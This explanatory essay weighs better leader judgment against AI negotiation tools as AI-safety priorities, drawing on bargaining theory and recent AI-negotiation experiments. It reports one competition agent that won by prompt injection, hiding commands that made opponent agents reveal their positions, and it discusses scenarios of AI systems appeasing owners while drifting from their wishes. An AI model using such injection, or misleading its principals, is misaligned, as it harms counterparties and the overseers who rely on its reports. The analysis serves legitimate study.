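# Improving leaders' judgment versus improving AI's ability to coordinate, as priorities for AI safety

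## The claim that AI will bargain for us, and the objection to it

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the field works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. But people want different things, and the governments and companies that build AI compete with one another. Each may see reason to hurry, skimp on precautions or threaten its rivals, even when all of them would be better off agreeing to hold back. Some researchers expect that once everyone has a capable AI system that serves them faithfully, the systems can negotiate an end to their users' conflicts. Sceptics answer that leaders may refuse the compromises on offer. In that case, work on leaders' judgment, the institutions that constrain them, or public debate might do more good.

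### The argument and its terms

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone or something else acts, such as a client with a lawyer, a state with an ambassador, or a company with software that trades for it. An AI delegate is a system that negotiates for a principal within limits the principal sets. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". Such a system can still make mistakes, including moral and psychological ones. In Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator wants them counts as aligned even if the operator doesn't. An intent-aligned delegate can therefore negotiate badly. Intent alignment also doesn't improve the principal's aims, so a reckless government's delegate would try to get what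 that government wants.

The bargaining range is the set of agreements that each side prefers to having no agreement. If a seller would rather have $300,000 than keep her house, and a buyer would pay up to $330,000 for it, every price between those figures is in the range. More generally, an agreement x is in the range when u(x) is greater than d for every side, where u(x) is what x is worth to that side and d is what that side gets if the talks fail.

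With these terms the argument that AI will bargain for us runs as follows.

1. Each side has a delegate that is faithful to it and skilled at negotiating.
2. The bargaining range is not empty.
3. The delegates find an agreement inside it.
4. The principals accept that agreement.

Therefore the sides end up with an outcome that each of them prefers to conflict.

The conclusion follows for the parties to the negotiation, but not for anyone without a delegate there. Two companies can strike a bargain that suits both and harms everybody else. The claim that the bargaining range is not empty also assumes that the parties can trust each other to keep the agreement. An agreement is worth little to a party that expects the other to break it, so the range often depends on verification, the means by which each party confirms that the other is keeping its word.

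### Critch and Christiano in 2021

The list above is reconstructed from points scattered through a discussion that began on 31 March 2021, when Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on the forum LessWrong. "Multipolar" describes a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. Critch told several stories in which humanity dies out in such a world and no single person or machine is to blame.

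In the main story, the Production Web, software firms release assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use them fall behind, so nearly all automate, and the most automated begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than banks or regulators can follow. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against anyone. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people are sure, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them, and the machines slowly use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

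Critch then retold the story with the same ending, first with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt and governments that demand reports, until the countries with looser rules pull ahead and the stricter ones give way. He called this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic because it reaches its result whoever carries out the steps, as a group walking to a restaurant gets there whoever is in front. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. In a shorter story, Flash War, two countries each build systems to detect an attack and threaten annihilation in return. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether software or misinformed officers give the order.

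The post proposes two kinds of remedy, which Critch thought complementary and "arguably necessary". One is to give every agent strong preferences against human extinction. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with each other.

Christiano replied in the comments that the stories would mostly not happen if each AI system were aligned with its own user. He asked why a company that served its shareholders would aim at production for its own sake. An aligned firm would also automate and trade at full speed, he granted, but the proceeds would go to people. He also asked why, if disaster approached, an aligned chief executive wouldn't "sit down with the board to discuss the situation openly". This is a short version of the bargaining argument, in which a faithful system sees trouble coming, explains it to its principal,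 and works with the other side's system towards something better. Another participant made the last step explicit by asking why several automated chief executives would not each bring their boards a coordination scheme and then broker it between companies.

Critch answered that by then the board has stopped meeting with its automated chief executive and told it to act alone, because check-ins slow the company down. The system may warn the directors that its decisions will drift from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano objected to calling such a system "aligned". He saw keeping owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want as a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch disagreed partly about vocabulary, since Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree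 and considered a machine that obeyed an order to hurry fairly well aligned.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure is. Critch feared that entities bent on growth would outcompete those that also care about human lives. Christiano thought the disadvantage of caring was tiny. He estimated that if the world on average saves 99% of its income and one group saves only 95%, that group's share of the world falls by about half in the time it takes the economy to grow 10,000-fold. Simple compounding gives an even smaller loss. If both earn the same return, the group's share falls to 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, of its starting value, a loss of less than a third. Critch did not dispute that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, and about a growth-minded faction inside one country whose gains come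 in steps too small to make the leaders of rival countries call a meeting. If he is right, the trouble would start before any negotiations began.

Carl Shulman, who joined the same discussion, argued most fully that principals would accept a deal. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe would tell the governments of the major powers that their own leaders stood to die in it. Those governments are few, can coerce the companies on their territory, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman put the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion of a world economy above $130 trillion, and China at over $14 trillion more. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by "knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put at least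 a 10% chance this century on two or more cultures giving up control of their technology step by step until humanity went extinct, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power.

Critch and Christiano gave opposite advice to new researchers. Critch held that companies will try to make their systems obey in any case, so an additional researcher should work on how AI-equipped companies and countries will bargain. Christiano answered that few people worked on alignment, that fields are hard to scale up quickly, and that customers might be satisfied with systems that merely look aligned. He acknowledged that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining". He thought improving cooperation was a better bet than some ways of making humanity more capable, but a worse bet than making people's and institutions' beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed with this comparison but cautioned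 that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, and that accurately expecting the other side to defect can make things worse.

### A delegate can sign only what its principal authorises

Critch told his story to show that bargaining needs more research, but it also illustrates a different difficulty. The board hears the automated chief executive's warning and overrules it. Critch's directors would at least have welcomed a bargain with their rivals, but other principals might not.

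In the house example, the seller might tell her agent to accept nothing under $350,000, though the bargaining range is still $300,000 to $330,000. Even if the agent is the best in the country and wholly loyal, the house will not sell, because the seller is unwilling to compromise by authorising an agreement inside the range. A delegate's loyalty and skill cannot supply that willingness. This is the objection to the bargaining argument, and it challenges the premise that principals accept what their delegates find. The talks can fail even if the other three premises are true.

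One might reply that a seller who turns down $330,000 evidently prefers her house to the money, so the range was empty all along. That is correct for one person who knows what she wants and judges her prospects well, but it is less convincing for states. A leader can overrate d, what the country gets without a deal, and so refuse terms that would leave it better off. A leader can also refuse a deal that would benefit the country but not the leader personally. Agreements also fail for other reasons, such as distrust or bad negotiating, and the objection does not count against a better delegate in those cases.

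Shulman's AI advisers are the best defence of the premise that principals will accept the deals their AIs negotiate. A faithful system can explain what refusing a deal is likely to bring, and on Christiano's account it also tries to help its principal clarify what they want. Some leaders would surely listen, especially if the alternative is their own death. But in this defence the AI saves the deal by advising a leader and correcting their picture of the world, and its bargaining skill has little to do with it. Anyone who relies on the defence has therefore already accepted that the outcome depends on leaders' judgment.

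The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, also posted to LessWrong, shows how much can depend on that judgment. Its hope is that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI about global politics will find the danger obvious, declare a worldwide moratorium on further development, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' agreement, at least nominally. Their aligned AI would enforce the moratorium, but they would still have to decide to declare it. The essay offers hope that they will, because humans sometimes do rise to a hard problem when motivated.

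How much the objection matters depends on which factor is the binding constraint, the one whose improvement would most raise the chance of a good outcome. In an invented example, delegates find a workable deal nine times in ten and principals accept it three times in ten, so talks succeed 27% of the time. Perfect delegates would raise that to 30%, while doubling the acceptance rate would raise it to 54%. If the two starting figures were swapped, improving the delegates would help more. The two rates are not fully independent, since a clever delegate may find terms that a proud leader finds easier to accept.

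The objection suggests three kinds of work outside the negotiations themselves. Work on leaders' judgment would change what losses the person with the power to sign expects from a refusal. Institutional checks, the rules and bodies that can inspect, veto or punish a leader's decisions, would change whether a leader can refuse alone and what the personal consequences of refusing are. Public deliberation, structured discussion in which citizens weigh an issue and state a joint view, would change what a leader can sign, or refuse to sign, without losing support at home.

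### Forethought's three groups of tools

Builders of AI tools use somewhat different categories. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sorts the applications most useful against existential risk into three groups. Epistemic applications, such as systems that forecast new technologies and their strategic consequences, help people anticipate challenges and think well about them. Coordination-enabling applications help groups work towards shared goals, as when automated negotiation finds laboratories or nations an alternative to racing that both prefer. Risk-targeted applications address a particular danger directly, for instance by automating alignment research.

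The first two groups correspond roughly to the two priorities in dispute. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and advisers, help people form accurate beliefs and reason well from them, so they are the natural way to improve leaders' judgment. Coordination tools, which include AI delegates, help parties find, make, monitor or enforce agreements. Forethought wants many more people to work on these three kinds of tools, around 30% of those who work on existential risk. Shulman suspected that the most important coordination problems arise early, between humans, while AI is still in development, in which case excellent AI negotiators that arrive later can't help with them. Forethought's proposal addresses this worry by deliberately speeding up the helpful applications, because when AI is advancing quickly, even a few months can decide whether a protective tool arrives before the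 danger it is meant for.

The division isn't always clear. Forethought files forecasting under epistemics, but it expects that a sufficiently trusted forecaster could also align expectations between parties. If two governments that disagree about whether a new system is dangerous both believe the same forecast, each can better estimate the consequences of failed talks, and they have less to argue about when they meet. Forecasting belongs to both groups because it can improve leaders' judgment and make negotiation easier. Institutional checks, however, have no group of their own. Democratic oversight comes up only as an example of the work that existing institutions do and that AI builders could help them automate.

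## Why agreements fail, and which remedy fits each cause

Whether a better negotiator, a better-informed leader or a stronger parliament would rescue an agreement depends on why the talks are failing. Political scientists have studied that question mostly through war, where it is hardest to answer. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked what stops them from doing so.

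### Splitting a prize worth 1

Fearon models war as a lottery. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability p and B takes it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a by fighting and B loses an amount b, so a fight is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A will accept any share of at least p − a. B, who keeps the rest, will concede any share up to p + b. The bargaining range between those two figures has a width of a + b, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

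Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would win with probability 0.6 and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A would therefore accept any share of at least 0.5, and B would concede at most 0.7, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If they split the prize 0.6 to 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it would expect from fighting.

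Greater strength shifts the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9, and A would get a bigger share but have no more reason to fight. Christopher Blattman, an economist and political scientist at the University of Chicago, drew the same distinction in a 2022 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Chris Blattman on War and Centralized Power (Ep. 149)*. He said that effective weapons or a capable government change what a state can extract from its rival, but don't necessarily change its interest in settling. The argument also applies to strikes and lawsuits, which waste what the parties could have divided. Blattman told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation with a podcast, that the scholars who study them are all talking about the same thing.

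Fearon's result needs three assumptions. Both sides know that there is one true probability of A winning, even if they disagree about what it is. Neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. The prize can be divided. The last assumption looks the weakest, since two princes can't share a throne. Fearon answered that states can usually add money, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link the dispute to another issue. He also noted that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

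Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the lottery idea further. If A and B let a weighted coin decide who gets an indivisible prize, with a 0.6 chance for A, their expected shares are 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from fighting. Some bargain of this kind always beats war. But the loser of the toss may refuse to hand over the prize, so indivisibility becomes a problem of trust.

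### Five ways to end without a deal

In the simplest failure, there is a range of deals that both sides would accept, but nobody finds it. A asks for a 0.8 share and B offers 0.4. Each takes the other's figure for a final position, and they fight, although giving A any share between 0.5 and 0.7 would have suited both. A better negotiator is the natural remedy, because someone only has to propose 0.6.

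But capable leaders miss the range too. Fearon argues that they can't find it just by asking each other, because each side has private information, such as what a war would cost it, and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that fighting would cost B 0.3 and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1, as in the original example. B would concede up to 0.9 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If A demands 0.9, it expects 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so it does better on average by making the larger demand and accepting a 40% risk of war.

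A can't escape the risk by asking B how much war would hurt it, because B will claim to be tough whether or not it is. Fearon proved that in his model, as long as A doesn't pick its demands at random, announcements that B can make without risk or sacrifice don't change the risk of war. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined B would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself start a war. A skilled negotiator can therefore reduce this kind of failure but can't eliminate it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in some bargaining problems, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made.

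In the other four cases, B offers its limit of 0.7, and A rejects it because A demands at least 0.75.

A may overrate its chance of winning. If it puts the chance at 0.85, it values a fight at 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. B still gives itself a 0.4 chance, so the two estimates add up to 1.25. The range of deals both sides would accept disappears when the sum exceeds 1 by more than their combined costs of fighting, and here the excess is 0.25 against costs of 0.2. The remedy is better judgment, and it needn't be perfect. If an adviser persuaded A to lower its estimate to 0.75, A would still be overconfident, but it would accept 0.65 and there would be a deal.

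Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. The Japanese had good reason for this estimate, because their spies had studied the Russian forces and they knew how much their own army had improved. They couldn't explain this to the Russians, who would have had no reason to believe them and might have used any details of the planned attack against them. Even an honest and clever adviser to the Tsar might have made the same mistake as Russia's leaders, so better judgment sometimes requires better evidence as well as better reasoning.

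A's leader may gain personally from fighting, perhaps by staying in office. If that benefit is worth 0.25 to him, he values a fight at 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while it is worth only 0.5 to his country. If he turns down an offer of 0.7, the country is 0.2 worse off. A better forecast won't change his decision because his estimate of the odds is already correct. The remedy is institutional checks, such as a legislature that can accept the deal without his consent or a court that can take the benefit away.

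A leader who bears none of the costs of war and gains nothing extra from it would hold out for 0.6, which would shrink the range to between 0.6 and 0.7 but not close it. Blattman told 80,000 Hours that leaders who ignore the costs are more willing to fight, and that a private incentive makes things worse. He cited Liberian warlords, who enriched themselves from diamonds and timber while the fighting lasted, and George Washington, whose pursuit of western land helped set off the French and Indian War.

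A may object to conceding any part of the prize, on principle or out of pride. Suppose that conceding feels to A like losing another 0.25. A share x is then worth only x − 0.25 to A. That value must be at least 0.5 for A to accept the share instead of fighting, so x must be at least 0.75. Because of what A values, no division is acceptable to both sides, even though A makes no mistake and neither side betrays the other. Blattman described the Ukrainians and the American revolutionaries in these terms, as people who refused to bargain over their liberty and would not regret it.

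The only full remedy is a change in values. Public deliberation may change them if citizens who talk a dispute through find that they care more about peace than about the principle. The change would not necessarily be an improvement, though, since Blattman thinks refusing to compromise on a principle can be noble or ignoble. A negotiator can sometimes help by finding terms that hurt less. If different wording cut the felt loss from 0.25 to 0.15, A would settle for 0.65.

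An agreement can fail because A doesn't trust B to deliver. If A expects to receive only two thirds of whatever B promises, B must promise at least 0.75 for A to expect 0.5. The remedy is verification, which again can be enough even if it is partial. A will accept a promise of 0.7 once it expects to receive at least 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of it. This assumes that B intends to keep its word. If B planned to deliver only two thirds, it could promise 0.9, A would expect 0.6, and the two would sign. Distrust therefore harms honest parties, who can't inflate their promises to make up for it.

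### When the danger is in plain sight

The remedy for distrust needs more care, because B can also break a bargain openly. Fearon was mainly interested in promises that B will have no reason to keep once it grows stronger. Suppose the prize is a yearly income of 1 for ten years, a war costs each side 0.1 once, and the winner keeps the income for good. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.5 from next year on. If A fights now, it expects 10 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 5.9, and B expects 3.9. Both sides would prefer a peace in which A receives 0.6 every year, which would give A 6.0 and B 4.0.

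But B can't commit to that peace. From next year B could expect 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 from a war, so it will never settle for less, leaving A at most 4.6 of the remaining 9. Even if B hands over all of this year's income, A gets no more than 5.6, so A does better to fight now. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack.

Powell generalised the condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus, which is what remains after each side takes what it could secure by force. In this example, the amount B could secure by force rises by 0.5, from 3.9 to 4.4, while the surplus is 10 − 5.9 − 3.9 = 0.2.

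Inspectors wouldn't help A here, because B would raise its demands openly. A would need a third party that could enforce B's promises, or a way to slow B's rise or share in it. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals take compensation, which removed their reason to attack. A government that expects a rival to become much stronger through its AI systems is in A's position. Verification may show that the rival is respecting today's limits, but not that it will restrain its demands after the limits expire.

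Verification helps more when the danger is a surprise attack. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A needs a share of 0.65 to refrain from attacking, but B will concede only 0.55 because it is also tempted to strike first. Monitors who gave early warning of an attack would reduce the advantage of surprise and could restore a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Fearon doubts that this advantage often eliminates the range by itself. Europe's leaders held extreme views about striking first in 1914, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks the advantage mostly narrows the range, leaving less room for other mistakes.

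### How common each cause is

Blattman sorts the causes of war into five groups that match the five cases almost one for one. His October 2022 essay for the Modern War Institute, *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, draws on his book *Why We Fight* and attributes wars to societies or leaders that are uncertain, biased, unaccountable, ideological or unreliable. Estimates of how often each cause operates are judgments based on well-known wars, and the people who make them disagree.

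Fearon set out to explain only wars between states whose leaders reason well and act for their country. He found two convincing causes, which in the example are the range that nobody finds and the promise that A can't trust. Taken alone, that result favours negotiators and verification over judgment and checks. But Fearon reached it by setting other causes aside, and his own remarks suggest that those causes matter too. In a footnote he calls wars that benefit leaders at their people's expense "very important empirically". In his conclusion he suggests that limits on human reasoning may account for more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. He argues that if secret information mattered so much, leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis would conclude that the other side was stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear instance of this.

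Powell thinks secrets are a poor explanation for long wars, because a few years of fighting should teach each side what the other can do. Yet many civil wars last longer than that. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Long wars between states are rarer. Only 13 of 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted three years or more. These figures support Powell's case for commitment problems only indirectly, because they measure how long wars last, and what prolongs a war may differ from what started it. Blattman told 80,000 Hours that blaming every long war on a commitment problem is a slight exaggeration, but that it is often true.

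In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain and France made Hitler larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy him, and war came closer as they learned more. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could not see "any way of accommodating him". An epistemic tool that had shown Halifax in 1938 what Hitler wanted might have improved British decisions without producing an agreement.

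Blattman puts most weight on leaders who answer to nobody. He told Conversations with Tyler that the concentration of power within a country may be the most important factor in history and the one his fellow political economists discuss least. In his essay, he argues that an unchecked ruler indulges his own ideology, hears less bad news, is harder for rivals to predict and can't make believable promises, which aggravates all five causes. If Blattman is right, institutional checks would address more causes than the example suggests, because they would also improve judgment and trust.

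Tyler Cowen, the economist hosting the podcast, objected that the First World War wasn't very centralised, since small countries dragged their larger allies into it. Blattman granted that scholars understand such coalitions poorly and that having many separate groups able to use violence can be destabilising. Checks on one leader would not stop an ally or a faction from starting a fight.

All this evidence concerns war, where refusing an agreement soon brings visible losses. A leader who refuses to limit AI development may see no losses for years, and may even see gains. Overconfidence and private benefit could therefore play a larger part than they do in war, though this is a guess.

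### Telling one refusal from another

In each of the last four cases, B offers 0.7 and A refuses, wanting at least 0.75. Someone who watched only the talks could not tell whether A needs a better forecast, a parliament, a change of heart or an inspector. Yet Blattman complained to 80,000 Hours that people who try to reduce violence often apply a standard package wherever they go. He compared them to a doctor who prescribes radiation therapy to a patient who has only said he feels ill.

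Asking A for its reasons helps only so much. A side that would accept 0.5 may insist on 0.75 because it hopes to get 0.7, so even a missed range can look like a refusal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Blattman for 80,000 Hours, recalled that both sides constantly seemed about to walk away during the Brexit talks, and that he learned to ignore this. But ignoring threats is dangerous. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

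A more reliable method is to change one thing at a time and see whether A's demand falls.

| Why A refuses 0.7 | What should lower A's demand | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A overrates its chance of winning | Evidence about the likely outcome that A trusts | A may hide its new estimate to keep a strong position |
| A's leader gains from fighting | Putting the offer to people who don't share the gain | They may depend on the leader or know only what he tells them |
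| A feels any concession as a loss | The same share on terms that don't look like surrender | A may claim a principle in order to get a better price |
| A doubts that B will deliver | Inspections, guarantees or payment in advance | A leader who wants to fight can call any safeguard inadequate |

A leader who gains from fighting has the most reason to distort the test, and claiming distrust is his best way to hide his motives. He can ask for more inspectors each time B agrees to some, and every request will sound prudent. If he runs out of plausible demands and still refuses, that is some evidence about his motives, but the talks may have lost months by then.

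Historians usually choose a war and trace its causes, and Blattman warns in his essay that this makes common conditions look decisive. Europe's leaders in 1914 were shortsighted nationalists, but largely the same people had come through repeated crises in the previous fifteen years without a general war. Learning why a refusal to settle leads to war requires comparing it with disputes that ended in a settlement.

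Some scholars doubt that individual wars can be explained at all. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Even a specialist can misjudge which principals will refuse to compromise. Blattman thought there were less than even odds that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, and later said he had mainly missed how firmly the Ukrainians and the American government would refuse to compromise.

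Causes also combine. In his essay, Blattman finds traces of all five in the invasion of Ukraine, though he thinks the shifting balance of power explains at most its timing. Suppose that, in the example, A overrates its chance of winning by 0.1 and its leader gains 0.15 from fighting, so A demands 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75. Correcting the estimate lowers the demand to 0.65, and removing the leader's gain instead lowers it to 0.6, so either remedy alone produces a deal.

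Now suppose that both faults are present, each as large as in its separate case. A puts its chance at 0.85, its leader gains 0.25, and A demands the entire prize. Either remedy alone lowers the demand only to 0.75, and the talks still fail. Someone who had spent years improving the leader's judgment would see no result and might conclude that judgment had never been the problem, even though the work had removed half of the obstacle.

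## What AI negotiators and monitors can do, and what they cannot

AI developers could build two of the remedies from the previous section, a better negotiator and a reliable inspector. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes how both might work, along with an AI arbitrator for disputes over existing agreements. All three need people's consent, but at different times, which determines how much a stubborn leader can block.

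### Where people have to agree

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each side has an AI delegate, and a neutral system mediates between them.

1. The principal tells the delegate openly what it wants. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks about anything important that remains unclear.
2. The delegate works out how the talks are likely to go and chooses a strategy.
3. The delegates talk to the mediator, which can hear each side's secrets but must not pass them on. A trusted third party runs the mediator. Where the stakes are higher, the parties might rely on cryptography and published code instead.
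4. The mediator looks for deals that every side would think well of and proposes them to the delegates. If a delegate can't confidently answer an important question for its principal, it goes back and asks.
5. Each delegate brings its principal a proposal, with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why it would be hard to get more.

The principals then accept or refuse the deal, so a leader who has decided against compromise can still block it. If leaders authorise the delegate in advance to sign, they only make the decision earlier, because a leader opposed to compromise would set limits that rule the deal out, like the house seller in the first section.

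AI arbitration requires the parties' consent before a dispute arises. For example, two companies put a clause in their contract that sends disputes to an AI adjudicator, and both confirm that the system has interpreted the key terms correctly. If they later have a dispute, the system collects documents, transaction logs and messages, interviews both companies and takes their evidence. It considers how the case looks under legal precedent, under ordinary morality and to each party, simulates a debate between those views and issues a reasoned judgment. If the companies have left money with a third party to cover disputes, the system can pay it out at once. The judgment doesn't need the loser's agreement, but the loser can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

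The parties therefore agree before they know who will lose, which is easier than agreeing afterwards. But courts enforce commercial contracts, and Forethought acknowledges that AI arbitration is useful only if the legal system enforces the decisions or the contract enforces itself. Governments have no comparable court above them, and although a third party can hold a government's money, it can't easily hold a disputed province. An AI arbitrator could rule that a country had broken a treaty without being able to make it comply. The rising power in the previous section would still be unable to commit itself to modest demands.

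In confidential monitoring, organisation A wants to prove something to organisation B without showing B its files. Together they choose an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reviews A's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then sends both organisations a report that answers the questions and states how good its access was and whether it encountered any attempt to mislead it. The auditor's copy of A's data is then erased. People have to agree to the process when A opens its files, and B's leaders have to decide what to do about the findings.

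None of the three is ready for high stakes. Forethought thinks current language models can do basic versions of most steps in arbitration, but they struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. The security that important negotiations would need doesn't exist yet. Monitoring looks harder, because an organisation with something to hide could feed the auditor false records, perhaps written by another AI system. One starting project Forethought suggests is a system that tries to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one.

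### How well language models bargain

The largest experiment so far is a competition run from MIT. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, all of which ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an early account, reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the final figures as 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations.

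Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but claimed less of the value in each. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal. The best all-round agent planned carefully before making offers and reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents disclose their bargaining positions. Walsh points out in the MIT Sloan article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. Forethought's scheme asks principals to confide in their delegates, so a delegate that an opponent can trick into revealing what it knows would be a serious liability.

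Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiators with real people and real goods. In December 2025, the company's AI model, Claude, briefly interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents, each with a $100 budget, then traded for them for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to swap the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Most volunteers said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, the participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

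Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which a weaker model represented some randomly chosen employees. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model handled the sale and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker on a scale where 4 was even-handed. If people can't tell when their delegate has done badly, asking them to approve its deals is a weak safeguard.

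AI agents can also agree often and still bargain poorly. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time, but 99.3% of the deals could have been made better for one side without hurting the other. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the two sides' combined available value. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, and 76.6% of the deals failed to include it.

Liang and Xu obtained better results from nine newer models in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 for ideal bargainers, and at the assumed costs of delay this wasted 21% to 34% of the gains. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations,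 while the strongest models never did.

These figures may not carry over to other settings. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can change with the model and configuration, and reports that agents do better with a structured procedure than in free conversation. Researchers disagree about how much a principal's instructions matter. Anthropic found no significant advantage from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. In the experimental marketplace described in *Agentic Interactions*, results varied at least as much between AI agents as between human negotiators, and depended on who had written the instructions. If that is typical, a principal's character still affects talks conducted by an AI system.

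### Whether anyone measured refusals

None of these experiments measured how often principals reject good deals that their delegates bring back. Anthropic's agents never returned for approval. Liang and Xu left out human approval to see what the models would do unaided. The MIT participants wrote instructions and waited for the results.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a private value assigned to each colour. Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of optional AI help powered by the same model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had already drafted, and a delegate played in the person's place. Groups without AI help captured about 54% of the possible gains, groups with the adviser did no better, and groups with the delegate captured about 62%. After the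 researchers corrected for three comparisons, the delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10), so it is only suggestive.

Participants nevertheless preferred the adviser, by 44% to 19%. They sent its offers unchanged only 70.6% of the time, although the AI's proposals created more joint value than the ones people wrote. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a "human filter" loses some of the value the AI finds. When players asked the coach about an offer from someone else, they kept their first answer 96% of the time, even if the coach advised the opposite. This is the closest figure to a refusal rate in these experiments, but it also includes people who accepted offers the coach thought they should reject. The players had not been told that the AI was better at the game than people, so some of their caution was reasonable. Unlike political leaders, they also did not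 have to answer to voters or risk losing office.

Other experiments suggest that people have good reasons to keep the final say and sign deals themselves. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining (2025)*, language models accepted most offers, while agents that used probability theory to calculate their best move often refused. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that committed its user to paying $900 for an iPhone he had hoped to buy for $500.

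The other side may also treat an AI delegate worse than a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left out the third. The screen described some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, the players described as AI earned about 18% less per round than the others. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. Participants may have thought an AI deserved less, or expected it to settle for less, which would be a fair guess about current language models.

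### Good deals that perfect negotiators would miss

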